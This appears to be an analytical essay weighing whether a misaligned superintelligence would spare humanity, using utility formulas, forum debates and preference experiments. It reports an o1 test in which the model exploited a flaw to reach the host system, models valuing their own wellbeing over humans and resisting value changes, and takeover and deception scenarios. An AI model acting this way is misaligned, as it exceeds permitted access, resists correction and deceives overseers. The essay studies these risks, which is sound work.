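His result depends on s being smaller than T, which stops being true once machines can replace human workers. Suppose the AI seizes the zinc mines and its machines extract 60 units per period from them. With S and T as before, δ would have to be at least 70/40, or 1.75, which is impossible, so the AI seizes the mines however patient it is. Patience even makes seizure more attractive, because a patient AI puts more value on the zinc it will get later. The threat to stop working also fails, because the mines, the land and the sunlight already exist and the AI can take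 them whether or not anyone works.

Thompson defends his assumption in a footnote that relies on comparative advantage. He says a superintelligence would have better uses for its processing power than making zinc. That may be true, but the superintelligence could leave the job to simple machines.

Thompson discusses a self-sufficient AI only briefly, in his conclusion. He thinks such an AI would have little reason to steal but might do people great harm as a side effect of its other activities. People might then pay it to do less harm, and the greater the harm, the more they would want to find a way to pay. But this AI would need nothing that humans make, so they would have nothing to offer it. Thompson's model is more convincing for a transitional period in which AIs have a lot of power but still depend on human workers.

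### An AI that wants little

A superintelligence might also leave people alone because it was content with a few gigawatts and had no use for the rest of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky doesn't rule out such an AI, but he argues that developers would go on to build others. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI gave up, Meta or some other company would carry on.

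He adds that companies want AIs that can cure cancer and ageing, and that nobody solves such problems without persistence. His example of persistence is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. In a security test, o1 was supposed to break into a program, but the program failed to start. The model found another flaw that gave it access to the system running the test, started the program itself, and had it print the answer.

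However, an AI can work very hard at a task without wanting unlimited resources. Yudkowsky also mentions the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn. But Stockfish never tries to acquire more computers to play better. Competition between companies clearly favours persistent AIs, but it is less clear that it favours AIs with unlimited ambitions.

Yudkowsky argues that training could leave an AI with a hundred different goals, and that one goal without an upper limit would be enough to make it seek a little more energy. He also thinks unlimited goals are simpler than goals with built-in limits on space, time and effort. This is plausible, but he only sketches the technical argument and says he includes it with some hesitation.

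Yudkowsky also argues that an AI with modest goals could build a successor that uses far more resources. Suppose an AI accepts any plan with a 99 percent chance of keeping its small home running. Building a second AI that does everything possible to protect that home would qualify, even if the second AI went on to use the whole Sun. Yudkowsky says this might even be the laziest option, just as a lazy person might be glad to have hard-working servants.

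But the first AI has no special reason to choose that plan over a modest one, and it might lose control of what it builds. Thompson mentions a 2018 paper in which the economist Joshua Gans argues that a paperclip-making AI might hold back from seizing all resources because it would have to delegate the work to other AIs that it might not be able to control. This is the best answer to the successor argument, and it is stronger for an AI that wants little, since that AI gains little by taking the risk. It gets weaker as the AI gets better at controlling what it builds, and Thompson assumes that a superintelligence could control what it builds. The modest AI would also have to make the cautious choice every time, whereas one ambitious successor might be enough to end the arrangement permanently.

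Greenblatt considers AIs that dislike change or don't care about rapid growth, but he thinks this possibility raises the chance of human survival only a little. If several AIs hold power and some want to expand, he says, they will do so unless the AIs agree not to or the others fight to stop them. Even AIs that don't want rapid growth might kill people as a side effect of their other activities. Such preferences would help most if a single modest AI took over and stopped anyone from building an ambitious one, but an AI that wants so little has less reason to take over.

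### What Greenblatt and Christiano concede

Greenblatt thinks extinction is unlikely overall, but he agrees with Soares and Yudkowsky that if AIs had effectively all power and no motive of their own or outside incentive to keep people alive, then, in his words, "all the humans would die". He thinks industrial expansion would probably be the cause.

Waste heat from an indifferent AI's industry could be enough on its own to kill people. Earth gives off heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If industry on the surface released as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun, Earth would have to radiate twice as much, and its absolute temperature would rise by about 19 percent, or roughly 50 degrees Celsius. Humanity's present power use would have to double about 13 times to reach that level, which would take around 15 months if it doubled every five weeks.

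Christiano concedes less. He agrees that an AI that developed as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill many people, but he doesn't say that everyone would die. He thinks death from a completely indifferent AI is possible but less likely than death from a war between AIs, a weak AI's attempt to take over, or an AI with other wishes about Earth or its people. Soares replied that Christiano seemed to have accepted his basic point. That is a fair reading, since Christiano's main objection is that an AI might well care about humans a little.

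## When does caring slightly produce a share of the resources?

An AI that cares slightly about humans may still give them nothing, because their share depends on how it weighs that concern against its other aims.

### Four ways to weigh a small concern

Let s be the share of reachable resources that the AI gives to humans, leaving 1 − s for its main aim. Let s₀, probably a billionth or less, be the share it must give up to spare humanity. Let G be the number of galaxies within reach, and let k and w measure how much the AI cares about humans.

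| The AI's aims | What it maximises | What humans get |
|---|---|---|
| Both linear | (1 − s) + ks, with k below 1 | Nothing |
| Both logarithmic | (1 − w) ln(1 − s) + w ln s | Exactly w |
| Concern for humans satiable, weighed against shares | (1 − s) + k · min(s/s₀, 1) | s₀ if k > s₀, otherwise nothing |
| Concern for humans satiable, weighed against galaxies | G(1 − s) + k · min(s/s₀, 1) | s₀ if k > G·s₀, otherwise nothing |

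If an AI's aims are linear in resources, each unit is worth 1 to the AI if it keeps the unit and k if humans get it. No value of k makes the AI prefer a small gift, because it keeps everything when k is below 1, even at 0.99, and gives everything away when k is above 1.

A logarithm rises by the same amount with every doubling, so each extra galaxy matters less than the one before. The logarithmic AI moves resources to humans until a little more would be worth the same in either use, which happens when w/s = (1 − w)/(1 − s), or s = w. A weight of a billionth therefore gives humans a billionth of the resources, however large the total. But the logarithm is a strong assumption. Since ln s falls without limit as s approaches zero, this AI would regard leaving humans with nothing as infinitely bad, even if w were tiny. Humans also get only the share w, which may be less than they need to survive.

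The satiable concern seems closer to what people mean by sparing humanity. The AI fully satisfies it by giving humans a share s₀ of the resources, and half satisfies it by giving them half that share, which might save half the population. Sparing everyone takes s₀ away from the AI's other goals and gains it k in value, so the AI does it if k is larger than s₀. Humans never get more than s₀, even if the AI cares about them a great deal.

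The last formula differs only in its unit. The AI now counts each galaxy as 1, so sparing humanity takes G·s₀ galaxies, and k is the number of galaxies the AI would give up to spare it.

### One preference, two results

Suppose an AI expects to control a single galaxy and would give up to a millionth of it to keep humanity alive. Suppose also that s₀ is a billionth. With G = 1, the last two formulas are identical, and the AI spares humanity because k is a thousand times larger than it needs to be.

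The AI then learns that it can reach 20 billion galaxies. Sparing humanity still means giving up a billionth of the total, which is now 20 galaxies. If the AI is willing to give up a millionth of whatever it has, humanity survives. If it is willing to give up only a millionth of one galaxy, its concern is too weak by a factor of 20 million, and it would have stopped sparing humanity once it expected to reach more than a thousand galaxies.

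These two AIs would treat people the same way while they expected to have only one galaxy, so an AI's good behaviour with modest resources is weak evidence of what it would do with vast ones.

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes on the Redwood Research site imagined an AI with absolute weights: −1 for killing one human, +10 for a star given to humans and +1,000 for a star for its own use. The commenter thought this AI would slow its expansion to avoid killing people, but give them only what they needed to stay alive and perhaps be happy.

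Caring slightly may not be enough to make an AI accept a long delay to spare humanity. If it values each human life at a thousandth of a star, killing 8 billion people would be as bad to it as losing 8 million stars, which is far more than the Solar System is worth to it. But at least 6,000 stars pass out of reach every second, so it would wait only about 20 minutes. To accept a month's delay, it would have to value each life at two stars or more. That doesn't seem like caring slightly, even though the share of resources it would give up is tiny.

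### Peaches and apples

A long dispute in the comments on Greenblatt's notes comes from the same difference. One commenter called it a fallacy to infer from slight caring that someone would give a slight percentage of resources. If peaches are worth $5 to you and apples five cents, you buy only peaches, rather than buying apples 1 percent of the time. Even if you like variety, you might not buy apples if they were only your tenth favourite fruit, because the top five might satisfy you.

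Greenblatt treated small motivations as enough unless something interfered. The commenter concluded the opposite, that they are not enough unless the AI has some extra feature, such as strongly diminishing returns on everything else it wants.

Greenblatt replied that he was assuming neither diminishing returns nor a taste for variety. He used "caring slightly" to mean being willing to give up the resources required, but described the peaches and apples example as "slight preferences". He agreed that the vast scale of the galaxies at stake could outweigh such a preference.

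This reply answers the charge of fallacy, but it requires the AI to care in a way that lasts after it discovers 20 billion galaxies. The peach example is a good objection to anyone who argues only that an AI would probably have some positive feeling towards people.

Another commenter made this point too. The commenter thought most AIs would prefer a world with humans to an otherwise identical world without them, because humans figure so heavily in AI training data, but that the actual choice is between a solar system with humans in it and one more solar system full of computers. A preference that only breaks ties would save humanity only if the AI gave up nothing by sparing it, and even a short delay would mean giving up something.

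The commenter with the peaches also questioned whether an AI's stated preferences would survive a long project. In a toy example, a language model chooses what to replace galaxies with, and one option is a preserved Earth. The model is more likely to pick options it cares about more, but it sometimes picks the others. If each replacement takes a single choice, a model that cares slightly about Earth has some chance of picking it every time. If each replacement takes many steps, the model has many opportunities to switch to something it prefers.

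Suppose an AI picks Earth 1 percent of the time and has to pick it at each of five independent steps. The chance that it does so all five times is one in ten billion, so a model's quick answer to a question about its values may be a poor guide to what it would build. This calculation doesn't apply to an AI that sticks to its plans, as a capable one presumably would.

Levin doubts that a rogue AI would calculate its losses in galaxies at all. When today's AIs defy people, he says, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinating, psychotic or consciously malicious persona. He imagines a physics experiment whose results upset an AI's picture of the world so badly that it sets out to kill everyone, even at great loss and risk to itself. None of the four formulas describes such an AI. But his evidence comes from systems much weaker than a superintelligence, and an AI would need fairly steady goals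 to run an industry across billions of galaxies.

### Insensitivity to scale

People are insensitive to scale when, for example, they would pay about as much to save two thousand birds as to save two hundred thousand. A critic in the same comment thread accused Greenblatt of assuming that a superintelligence would share this human failing. The critic wrote that people might naturally spend a fixed fraction of their resources on a small concern, but that an advanced mind was especially unlikely to do so, because applying the same habit generally would badly damage its abilities. The critic cited no evidence for this.

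If an AI that cares proportionally discovers that the universe is twice as large as it thought, it becomes willing to give up twice as many galaxies for the same 8 billion people. This makes the objection seem strong, but the AI need not be making a mistake. With logarithmic value, giving up a small share s₀ reduces the value it gets by −ln(1 − s₀), which is almost exactly s₀ whatever the total. The AI offers more galaxies because each one now matters less to it, and it values the people the same as before.

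Returns have to diminish quickly for this to work. If value grows with the square root of resources, the AI in the earlier example, which would give up a millionth of its only galaxy, still lets humanity die when it learns of the other 20 billion galaxies. Its concern is too weak by a factor of about 140, compared with 20 million if value is proportional to resources.

The critic is wrong to assume that diminishing returns would generally damage an AI's abilities. An AI that values resources logarithmically still prefers more galaxies to fewer, and when outcomes are certain, it ranks them in the same order as an AI that values resources linearly. The two behave differently when they gamble. Suppose each can repeatedly bet any part of its resources, with a 60 percent chance of doubling the stake and a 40 percent chance of losing it. The linear AI stakes everything each time, since that gives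 the highest average result, and has a more than 99 percent chance of losing everything within ten rounds. The logarithmic AI stakes a fifth of what it has each time and will very probably grow rich if it keeps going.

Greenblatt answered that some kinds of caring don't depend on how rich one is. A person may be willing to spend a billionth of their wealth on something even after learning that they are extremely rich and that the money would buy many other things they want. Other preferences depend on the alternatives, so the person spends a smaller fraction as their wealth grows. He expects an AI to have the first kind, though he claims only that this is plausible. He and the critic were both guessing about how an AI's values would form.

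### Drives that bargain over a budget

The commenter who wrote about peaches agreed that proportional caring describes some human behaviour. It would also describe a mind made up of many parts with their own goals that make decisions somewhat like a parliament. But the commenter thought it was a poor description of a generic AI trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.

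A mind of this kind could give humans a share even if none of its drives had diminishing returns. Suppose one drive favours giving as much as possible to the main aim, and another favours giving as much as possible to humans. Adding the two together, as in the linear formula, leaves humans with nothing. But suppose either drive can block a plan, and the AI settles the conflict by the bargaining rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed, adjusted for drives of unequal strength. It then chooses the s that maximises

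(1 − s)^(1 − w) × s^w

The logarithm of this expression is the logarithmic formula in the table, so humans get exactly w.

Humans get this much only if the weaker drive can block plans. Suppose that without an agreement the AI would put a share d of its resources into the main aim and waste the rest. The bargain then covers only the resources that would have been wasted, so humans get w(1 − d). If the main drive can control the AI's behaviour almost alone, d is close to 1 and humans get almost nothing. A faint liking for humans might have no influence on the AI's behaviour.

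An AI might also replace this bargaining with a single set of goals with fixed weights. If it scores each drive by how close that drive comes to its best possible outcome, it will weigh humans against shares of the resources and spare them if k is larger than s₀. If it sets the weights in terms of galaxies before it knows how many there are, humans may lose everything when it finds out.

One commenter gave about a 50 percent chance that an AI able to reason about its goals would end up effectively maximising its single strongest motive. Today's language models seem to have a range of motives, including kindness, but the commenter thought that pressure towards stable goals might favour a single dominant motive over a mix of several. Greenblatt answered that he wasn't particularly assuming the AI would have a human-like range of interests.

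Christiano observes that human societies would pay for a great many minor goals, but this could happen without anyone dividing a budget in proportion to how much they care about each goal. If one person in a million gave everything to protect birds and everyone else gave nothing, about a millionth of the society's income would go to birds. Individual people do support several causes at once, so the observation has some bearing on proportional caring in single minds. It applies better to a society of AIs, provided they respect one another's property. Among a billion equally rich AIs, one devoted to humans would own a billionth of everything, and could compensate the others for a month's delay with a sixtieth of its wealth.

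### Respect as a limit on conduct

All four formulas assume that the AI judges a plan only by where the resources end up. Greenblatt agrees that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not keep humans alive, since it would have no reason to favour whoever was using the matter first. But he points out that people have other motives too. Even fairly utilitarian people, who judge actions by the total good they produce, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

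An AI with such a motive rules out any plan that kills the people already present, then picks the best remaining plan for its main aim. The number of galaxies doesn't matter, because the AI never compares the people with what it could gain by killing them. Even if it would break this rule when keeping it meant giving up more than a millionth of all resources, it would still keep it when that meant giving up a billionth. A limit set as a number of galaxies, rather than as a fraction, would be less reliable for the reason given earlier.

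An AI that has taken over can't have respected people's wishes absolutely, because nearly everyone would have objected to the takeover. To leave people a share, it must be willing to override their wishes to gain the whole universe, but not to gain the last billionth of it. This is consistent, in the same way that a person who would lie to save a life may refuse to lie for ten dollars.

Levin considers the opposite combination, in which an AI takes over without killing people and then lets its industry kill billions of them. He thinks this requires a "Goldilocks-level" preference, strong enough for the AI to choose a probably harder takeover that kills nobody, but too weak for it to mind the later deaths. He is right that this would be strange. If the AI accepted a 1 percent lower chance of success to avoid killing people, it would give up, on average, about ten million times the resources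 needed to spare Earth. The combination is more plausible if the takeover that killed nobody was also the easiest.

Greenblatt argued that this kind of respect is plausible by asking what humans would do if they controlled the future and met aliens who wanted to keep living on their own planet rather than be turned into computers. He doubted that humans would do anything as bad as killing them.

The commenter he was answering replied by imagining a planet of conscious beings who value paperclips, among other things, and whose children could grow up to enjoy a strange kind of fun. But by their conventional morality, the best future is one in which they build a superintelligence that turns everyone, including the children, into paperclips. They would resist any attempt to stop them and would not accept paperclips made elsewhere as compensation. The commenter predicted that a large faction of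 humans would demand violent intervention.

That prediction is believable, and it shows that respect can fail even when sparing someone would take almost no resources. The humans in the example would intervene to protect the children, not to obtain the planet's matter. An AI could likewise override people's wishes because it disapproved of how they lived, and having more galaxies wouldn't make it more tolerant. Another commenter expected humans to upload the aliens regardless of the aliens' wishes, because the same matter could then support vastly more minds. Those humans would be acting for efficiency, so Greenblatt's kind of respect would have prevented the uploading.

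A rule protecting those already present would also leave out people not yet born. An AI could follow the rule by letting everyone alive today live out their lives but allowing no more children, unless it also respected people's wish to have children.

### A billion other small concerns

One commenter saw no reason to be confident that an AI that cared slightly about humans would set aside a fraction of its resources for them and have no competing concerns. The commenter argued that it might also care about an almost endless number of other things, each as much as humans or more. Or it might decide the best use of each block of resources separately and never choose humans.

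Greenblatt later estimated a chance of about 35 percent that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. The commenter thought this was high, given the unknown other things an AI might care about, but not crazy. Elsewhere in the thread, Greenblatt had guessed that there was a roughly 50 percent chance of an AI being kind enough to want to keep humans alive.

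How much the competition matters depends again on the form of the AI's values. With logarithmic value, each concern gets its own strength divided by the total strength of all of them. Give the main aim a strength of 1 and humans a strength of a billionth, then add rivals exactly as strong as the concern for humans:

| Number of rival concerns | Humans' share | Delay this would pay for |
|---|---|---|
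| None | 1 in 1 billion | 5 years |
| 1 billion | 1 in 2 billion | 2½ years |
| 10 billion | 1 in 11 billion | 5½ months |
| 100 billion | 1 in 101 billion | 18 days |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 1 trillion | 2 days |

A billion competing concerns would only halve humanity's share. It would take about 60 billion to reduce it below the amount lost to a month's delay. An AI could conceivably have that many concerns if it cared separately about every possible kind of creature or pattern, but it seems unlikely that each would be as strong as its concern for the civilisation that built it.

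Suppose an AI has concerns that can be fully satisfied, and it satisfies each one that matters more to it than the share of resources its main aim would lose. Its other concerns then don't affect whether it provides for humans until together they use up all the resources. If a billion concerns each required a separate month's delay, one after another, the AI would wait 83 million years and lose less than 2 percent of the galaxies. If the resources did run out, the AI would first satisfy the concerns that gave it the most value for the resources they used, and humans would rank fairly high because they need so little.

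The competition would be tighter during the first months, when the AI controlled little beyond what it had built on Earth. If it spent only a billionth of its resources on humans at each moment, they would get almost nothing at first. A billionth of humanity's present power use is about 20 kilowatts, roughly what 200 human bodies use. To save everyone, the AI would have to spend far more than that share at the start and less later. An AI that planned over its whole future would do this easily, but one that split each month's output among its drives might not.

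An AI that cares about several things can sometimes protect them all with the same resources. One commenter argued that an AI which cared as much about whales and chimpanzees as about people would need far more resources to protect most humans, since there are so many animals and their ecosystems are hard to untangle. Greenblatt thought it natural for an AI to care more about what humans want. The commenter's objection is strong if the AI plans to move everyone into shelters, but much weaker if it leaves Earth intact, because the delay this causes to the AI's plans would save the whales too.

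Other concerns conflict no matter how many galaxies there are, because they are about Earth, and there is only one. The commenter with the peaches warned that an AI that acted on slight preferences might try to make Earth more beautiful, save its ecosystems or fill it with law-abiding residents, in ways that killed everyone living there. Greenblatt answered that the AI could do something else with the planet and still keep humans alive with few resources. Housing people in shelters would resolve a conflict over land and oceans, but it wouldn't help if the AI wanted to change the people themselves.

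## Would a misaligned AI care about humans, and in a way they would want?

A misaligned AI might well care about humans a little, since its developers would have trained it on human writing and rewarded it for pleasing people. But no experiment can yet detect a concern as small as one part in a billion, and an AI could care about people in many ways that they would hate. Christiano and Soares argued about both problems in 2023, in the comments on another of Soares's essays, and later discussions still draw on their exchange.

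### Christiano's case for slight kindness

Christiano uses "kindness" narrowly, to mean caring whether weaker beings who already exist get what they want. Someone who only liked how cows look could replace them with prettier cow-shaped objects. A person who is kind in this sense cares at least a little about the actual cows and tries to understand what they want. Christiano measures a mind's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend on helping such beings get what they want.

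He starts with humans, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed. People kill cows when it helps them achieve other goals, but he thinks they wouldn't do it for arbitrarily small gains. He estimates that humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on protecting the wishes of weaker creatures. Soares and Yudkowsky seem to him about 90 percent confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. To believe that, they must expect an AI to be at least a million times less kind than people, and he sees no good reason for such confidence.

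Christiano also argues that a mind with many different drives is likely to include some kindness. Suppose a mind has n equally strong drives, and each has an independent chance p of being kind. The chance that at least one of them is kind is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each drive independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being kind, a mind with a single drive is almost certainly unkind, but a mind with a thousand drives has a 63 percent chance of including at least one kind drive. If the drives are weighted equally, a kind one would hold a thousandth of the total weight, which is a million times more than a billionth.

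Real drives aren't independent, and Christiano says only that an AI is more likely to care about humans if its drives are less alike. A single training process shapes all of an AI's drives, so a thousand of them might provide only a few separate chances that it cares about humans.

He adds that neither evolution nor training would noticeably select against such slight kindness, because a mind that gives up a trillionth of its resources performs almost exactly as well as one that gives up nothing. Whether an AI ended up slightly kind would then depend on accidents of how minds form. This is a good argument against being nearly certain that an AI would have no kindness at all, but it isn't a reason to expect any, because training wouldn't favour such slight kindness either.

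Some commenters thought Christiano was too generous to humans. One said that people devote far more resources to eating animals than to protecting them. They do, but meat, cheese and eggs make up a large part of what people eat, while an AI would gain perhaps a billionth more resources by killing humanity. Another commenter noted that human kindness has often not extended at all beyond a person's own group, and that the same species produced both Gandhi and Hitler. This objection is stronger, because Christiano's figure is for humanity as a whole, and an AI that resembled one person might resemble someone with no concern for outsiders.

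### Is human kindness an accident?

In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues that kindness met needs our ancestors could have met in many other ways. A species might cooperate by keeping exact accounts of favours and feel nothing for anyone. He thinks human kindness depends on details of ancestral life and on the brain's design, with its many slow neurons working in parallel on very little energy. Empathy seems to him to depend especially on quirks of that design. If people understand one another partly by imagining themselves in the other's place, thinking about someone's pain is itself unpleasant. An AI might predict the same pain accurately without feeling any discomfort.

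Yudkowsky has listed about ten causes of human kindness. Early humans had to trade favours, for instance, and weren't clever enough to keep track of favours and kinship explicitly. They lived among allies, used empathy to model other people, and later acquired religions and a belief in objective morality. Christiano takes Yudkowsky to mean that aliens might have a 5 percent chance of being kind and AIs almost none.

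Christiano thinks a long list of causes supports the opposite conclusion. If ten independent influences of similar size add up to produce kindness, it varies, relative to its average, only about a third as much as it would with a single influence. Humans are then less likely to be unusual, and other minds will have influences of their own. But if kindness requires all ten together, another kind of mind would have only about a one in a thousand chance of getting them all, even if each had a 50 percent chance of occurring. Christiano sees no sign that human kindness needed a special combination, and Yudkowsky's examples do look more like separate contributions than parts that only work together.

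AIs already have several possible sources of kindness. Christiano points out that developers train them to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and that treating humans well is a very good strategy during training. People also strongly expect AIs to appear kind. Yudkowsky answers that such training leads to "ice cream and condoms". Evolution gave humans a taste for sugar and fat, and a desire for sex, because these helped them survive and have children, but people later invented ways to satisfy the desires without serving either purpose. An AI trained to please people might likewise find something that satisfies it better than pleased people do.

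Christiano replies that similar and apparently weaker influences made humans kind, and that this kindness has lasted in conditions very different from those in which it evolved. That is a fair answer if the dispute is about whether any concern for humans would survive. Yudkowsky's comparison is more worrying as a prediction of what that concern would become, since an AI that wanted a substitute for pleased people would still want something similar to people.

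In any case, humans are only one example, so their kindness is weak evidence that an AI would be kind. Christiano considers the objection that every species might look at its own oddities and assume they are common. He answers that any species about to build a powerful AI would ask whether the AI will be kind, so humans didn't choose the question because they happen to be kind. The objection would succeed if they had asked whether AIs will like art.

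It is still unclear how much to infer from a single case. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples, gives a two-thirds chance of success after one success in one trial. But the rule assumes the next case comes from the same population, and Soares denies that humans and AIs do. He summarised Christiano's reasoning as starting from a chance of about 50 percent, which arguments about human peculiarities reduce to perhaps 10 percent, but not to 0.1 percent.

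### Training after an AI becomes capable

Christiano found one reply compelling. Evolution shaped human feelings when our ancestors couldn't calculate all the consequences of their actions, and kind feelings made them cooperate even when they couldn't see that cooperation would benefit them. If evolution had kept shaping them after they became clever, it might have replaced those feelings with calculation, leaving people who were kind only when they had something to gain. Developers, however, keep training an AI as it becomes more capable, so they could remove kindness that it picked up earlier.

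He doesn't think this works unless kindness puts the AI at a disadvantage in training. An AI that earns its reward by helping people usually loses nothing by being kind to them. But he agrees that developers would eliminate kindness if they trained an AI for long enough on tasks where it was a serious liability.

This concession weakens his claim that nothing selects against tiny amounts of kindness. Training acts on what the AI does in each task, where even a faint concern for others may have a visible effect, not on the share of the galaxies it will one day give away. Suppose developers reward an AI for profits in a simulated market, and it earns 2 percent less because it won't deceive a confused customer. Training would then work against that reluctance, even if the same motive would later lead the AI to give up only a billionth of the universe.

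Competition could have the same effect after developers lose control. One commenter imagined many generations of AIs building other AIs, with those best at seizing resources becoming more common. Slight concern for humans would disappear unless the AIs learned to cooperate early enough. Greenblatt replied that an AI that cared about humans could do whatever it needed to stay competitive, then act on its concern later. He accepted that in an all-out race, saving people might take more resources than an AI with a millionth or a billionth of kindness could spare, but he expected the AIs to reach an agreement before their industry boiled the oceans. The commenter's worry applies mainly to early AIs, which might be too short-sighted to hide their concern and wait.

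The answer also depends on how an AI becomes misaligned, and some commenters traced the whole disagreement to this. If an AI learns an inaccurate version of what its developers wanted, human welfare could easily remain among its goals. There is much less reason to expect any concern for people if the AI pursues an unrelated goal and only pretends to share its developers' goals.

### What experiments on current models have found

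Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers presented each pair in both orders. They then gave every outcome x an average value μₓ and a variance σₓ², chosen to match how often a model preferred x to some other outcome y:

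P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the gap between two values into a probability. With no gap, the model chooses each outcome half the time. When the gap equals the square root in the formula, it chooses the higher-valued one 84 percent of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest models, the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a loop (x over y, y over z and z over x) fell below 1 percent. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60 percent of the time.

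The researchers also calculated how much of one good a model would trade for another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. Larger models generally disliked outcomes in which they gained power by force, though a few capable ones did not. Larger models also disliked having their values changed. That dislike might preserve a model's concern for people, but it would make a model with bad values harder to correct.

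The exchange rates depend heavily on wording. A reader who reran part of the experiment thought that GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, was treating the options as two pieces of news rather than as mutually exclusive choices. With the original wording, he found that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life at 6.2 American lives and one atheist life at 5.9 Christian lives. When he stated that the other group would die, the figures fell to 1.7 and 1.4 respectively. In a smaller test, GPT-4o mini valued healthy years for "you" much more when the question didn't mention that "you" was an AI, so the apparent selfishness might partly be a misunderstanding.

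Mazeika replied that his team had deliberately asked about states of the world and that the new wording described different states. He also said that letting the models reason before they answered brought the exchange rates much closer to one. The critic's results make it hard to believe that a model places the same value on a human life from question to question, though they don't show that the models have no preferences.

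Forcing a choice can also make indifference look like a preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that two options were equal or that the choice depended on circumstances. When asked directly about their preferences, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2 and 100 percent of the time. Some models also stayed neutral in nearly all of the concrete scenarios. A model that picks human survival only because it has to choose may have just a tie-breaking preference for it.

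Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they claimed to prefer. They first ranked seven models' preferences among policies and among lives to save, which included people of various religions and nationalities and animals of various species. The rankings were consistent and correctly predicted 94.4 percent of the choices that the researchers had set aside. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. The researchers told the model in each prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. Three other language models, which were not shown the promised outcomes, compared the results.

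| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A plea to do excellent work, or no plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, or "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause, or no cause at all | 40.5% |

The models' own preferences made no detectable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas a plea for effort improved the work in 25 of them. The low score for harmful causes is more encouraging for Christiano's side. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and the models produced worse work for those causes even after outright refusals were removed. Training can apparently give a model an aversion to harm that affects its behavior, though these models were only writing texts and had nothing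 to gain by helping.

If AIs learn their morals from people, they may learn how people treat weaker creatures. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) reports that language models recognise statements that discriminate against animals but often judge them morally acceptable, especially when the animals are farmed. The researchers think this probably reflects the societies that produced the training text. An AI with that outlook might spare humans when it had nothing to gain from harming them, as Christiano expects, but still sacrifice them whenever doing so was useful.

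A good character by human standards would not guarantee safety either. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained models on written principles. Some principles encouraged beliefs and habits that would help the model flourish if it had welfare, and others encouraged those that would make it less dangerous to humanity. The researchers found a substantial trade-off between flourishing and safety. Approaches to reducing the danger usually put an AI's goals, and even its sense of its own worth, under human control, and few people would say that a person controlled in this way was flourishing.

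The argument from spare resources depends on whether an AI would give up a billionth of everything it could reach to keep humanity alive. None of these experiments comes close to measuring this, because they compare some lives with others, or some years of good health with others, and find ratios of perhaps ten to one. A researcher could ask a model whether it would make that sacrifice, but its answer would again be only a statement.

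### Why good behaviour under oversight is weak evidence

An AI that people can retrain or switch off has good reasons to treat them well whether or not it cares about them. Suppose that before seeing any of its behaviour, someone gives a 30 percent chance that an AI cares slightly about humans. A caring AI would pass a test of kindness 99 percent of the time. An indifferent AI would pass 95 percent of the time, because failing leads to retraining. If the AI passes, the chance that it cares becomes

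(0.30 × 0.99) / (0.30 × 0.99 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 0.309

So the test raises the estimate from 30 percent to just under 31 percent. Repeating the test would help only if the AI's answers were independent, but an indifferent AI that had learned to pass one such test would probably pass the next.

This problem can arise even if the AI isn't plotting anything, because training might have given it habits that lead to kind behaviour only in the situations it has met so far. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against assuming that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time is 95 percent nice and will therefore give people a decent share of the future. Such an AI has chosen only among the options its users gave it, but a superintelligence could rebuild the world. People would then flourish only if their flourishing were part of the outcome it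 most preferred among all those it could bring about.

An AI's good behaviour is still some evidence that it cares about humans. One commenter argued that an AI built from a language model would start out with roughly the range of kindness found in human writing, and that rewarding it for being helpful and harmless should increase that kindness. The commenter also said that ten years ago many people on the same forum expected developers to train AIs mainly by rewarding success at tasks, which seemed likely to produce almost no kindness. That expectation was at least partly wrong, so zero kindness is no longer the natural starting guess. Another commenter doubted that today's models have preferences in any meaningful sense, in which case even their kindest replies might not come from a wish to be kind. Behaviour under supervision also mostly shows how an AI acts when kindness benefits it,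 and people need to know whether it would still be kind without that benefit.

### What would the AI care about?

Soares accepts that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources satisfying their preferences in exactly the right way. He calls a willingness to spend resources on the preferences of existing weaker agents "pseudokindness", because he thinks "kindness" suggests too much. An AI could be pseudokind and still have a strange idea of what counts as an agent, what an agent's preferences are, or what it means to satisfy them.

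He doubts that even humans are pseudokind. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into wiser creatures that understood friendship. He expects that humans who met a young alien species would similarly want to teach it about friendship before granting its wishes. If he is right, humans, who are Christiano's only example of minds that help weaker beings on those beings' own terms, don't do so.

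Abundant resources would not protect humanity if an AI preferred something similar to humans. Even if the AI did not mind giving up a billionth of its resources, it could use that billionth for the thing it preferred instead of for humanity.

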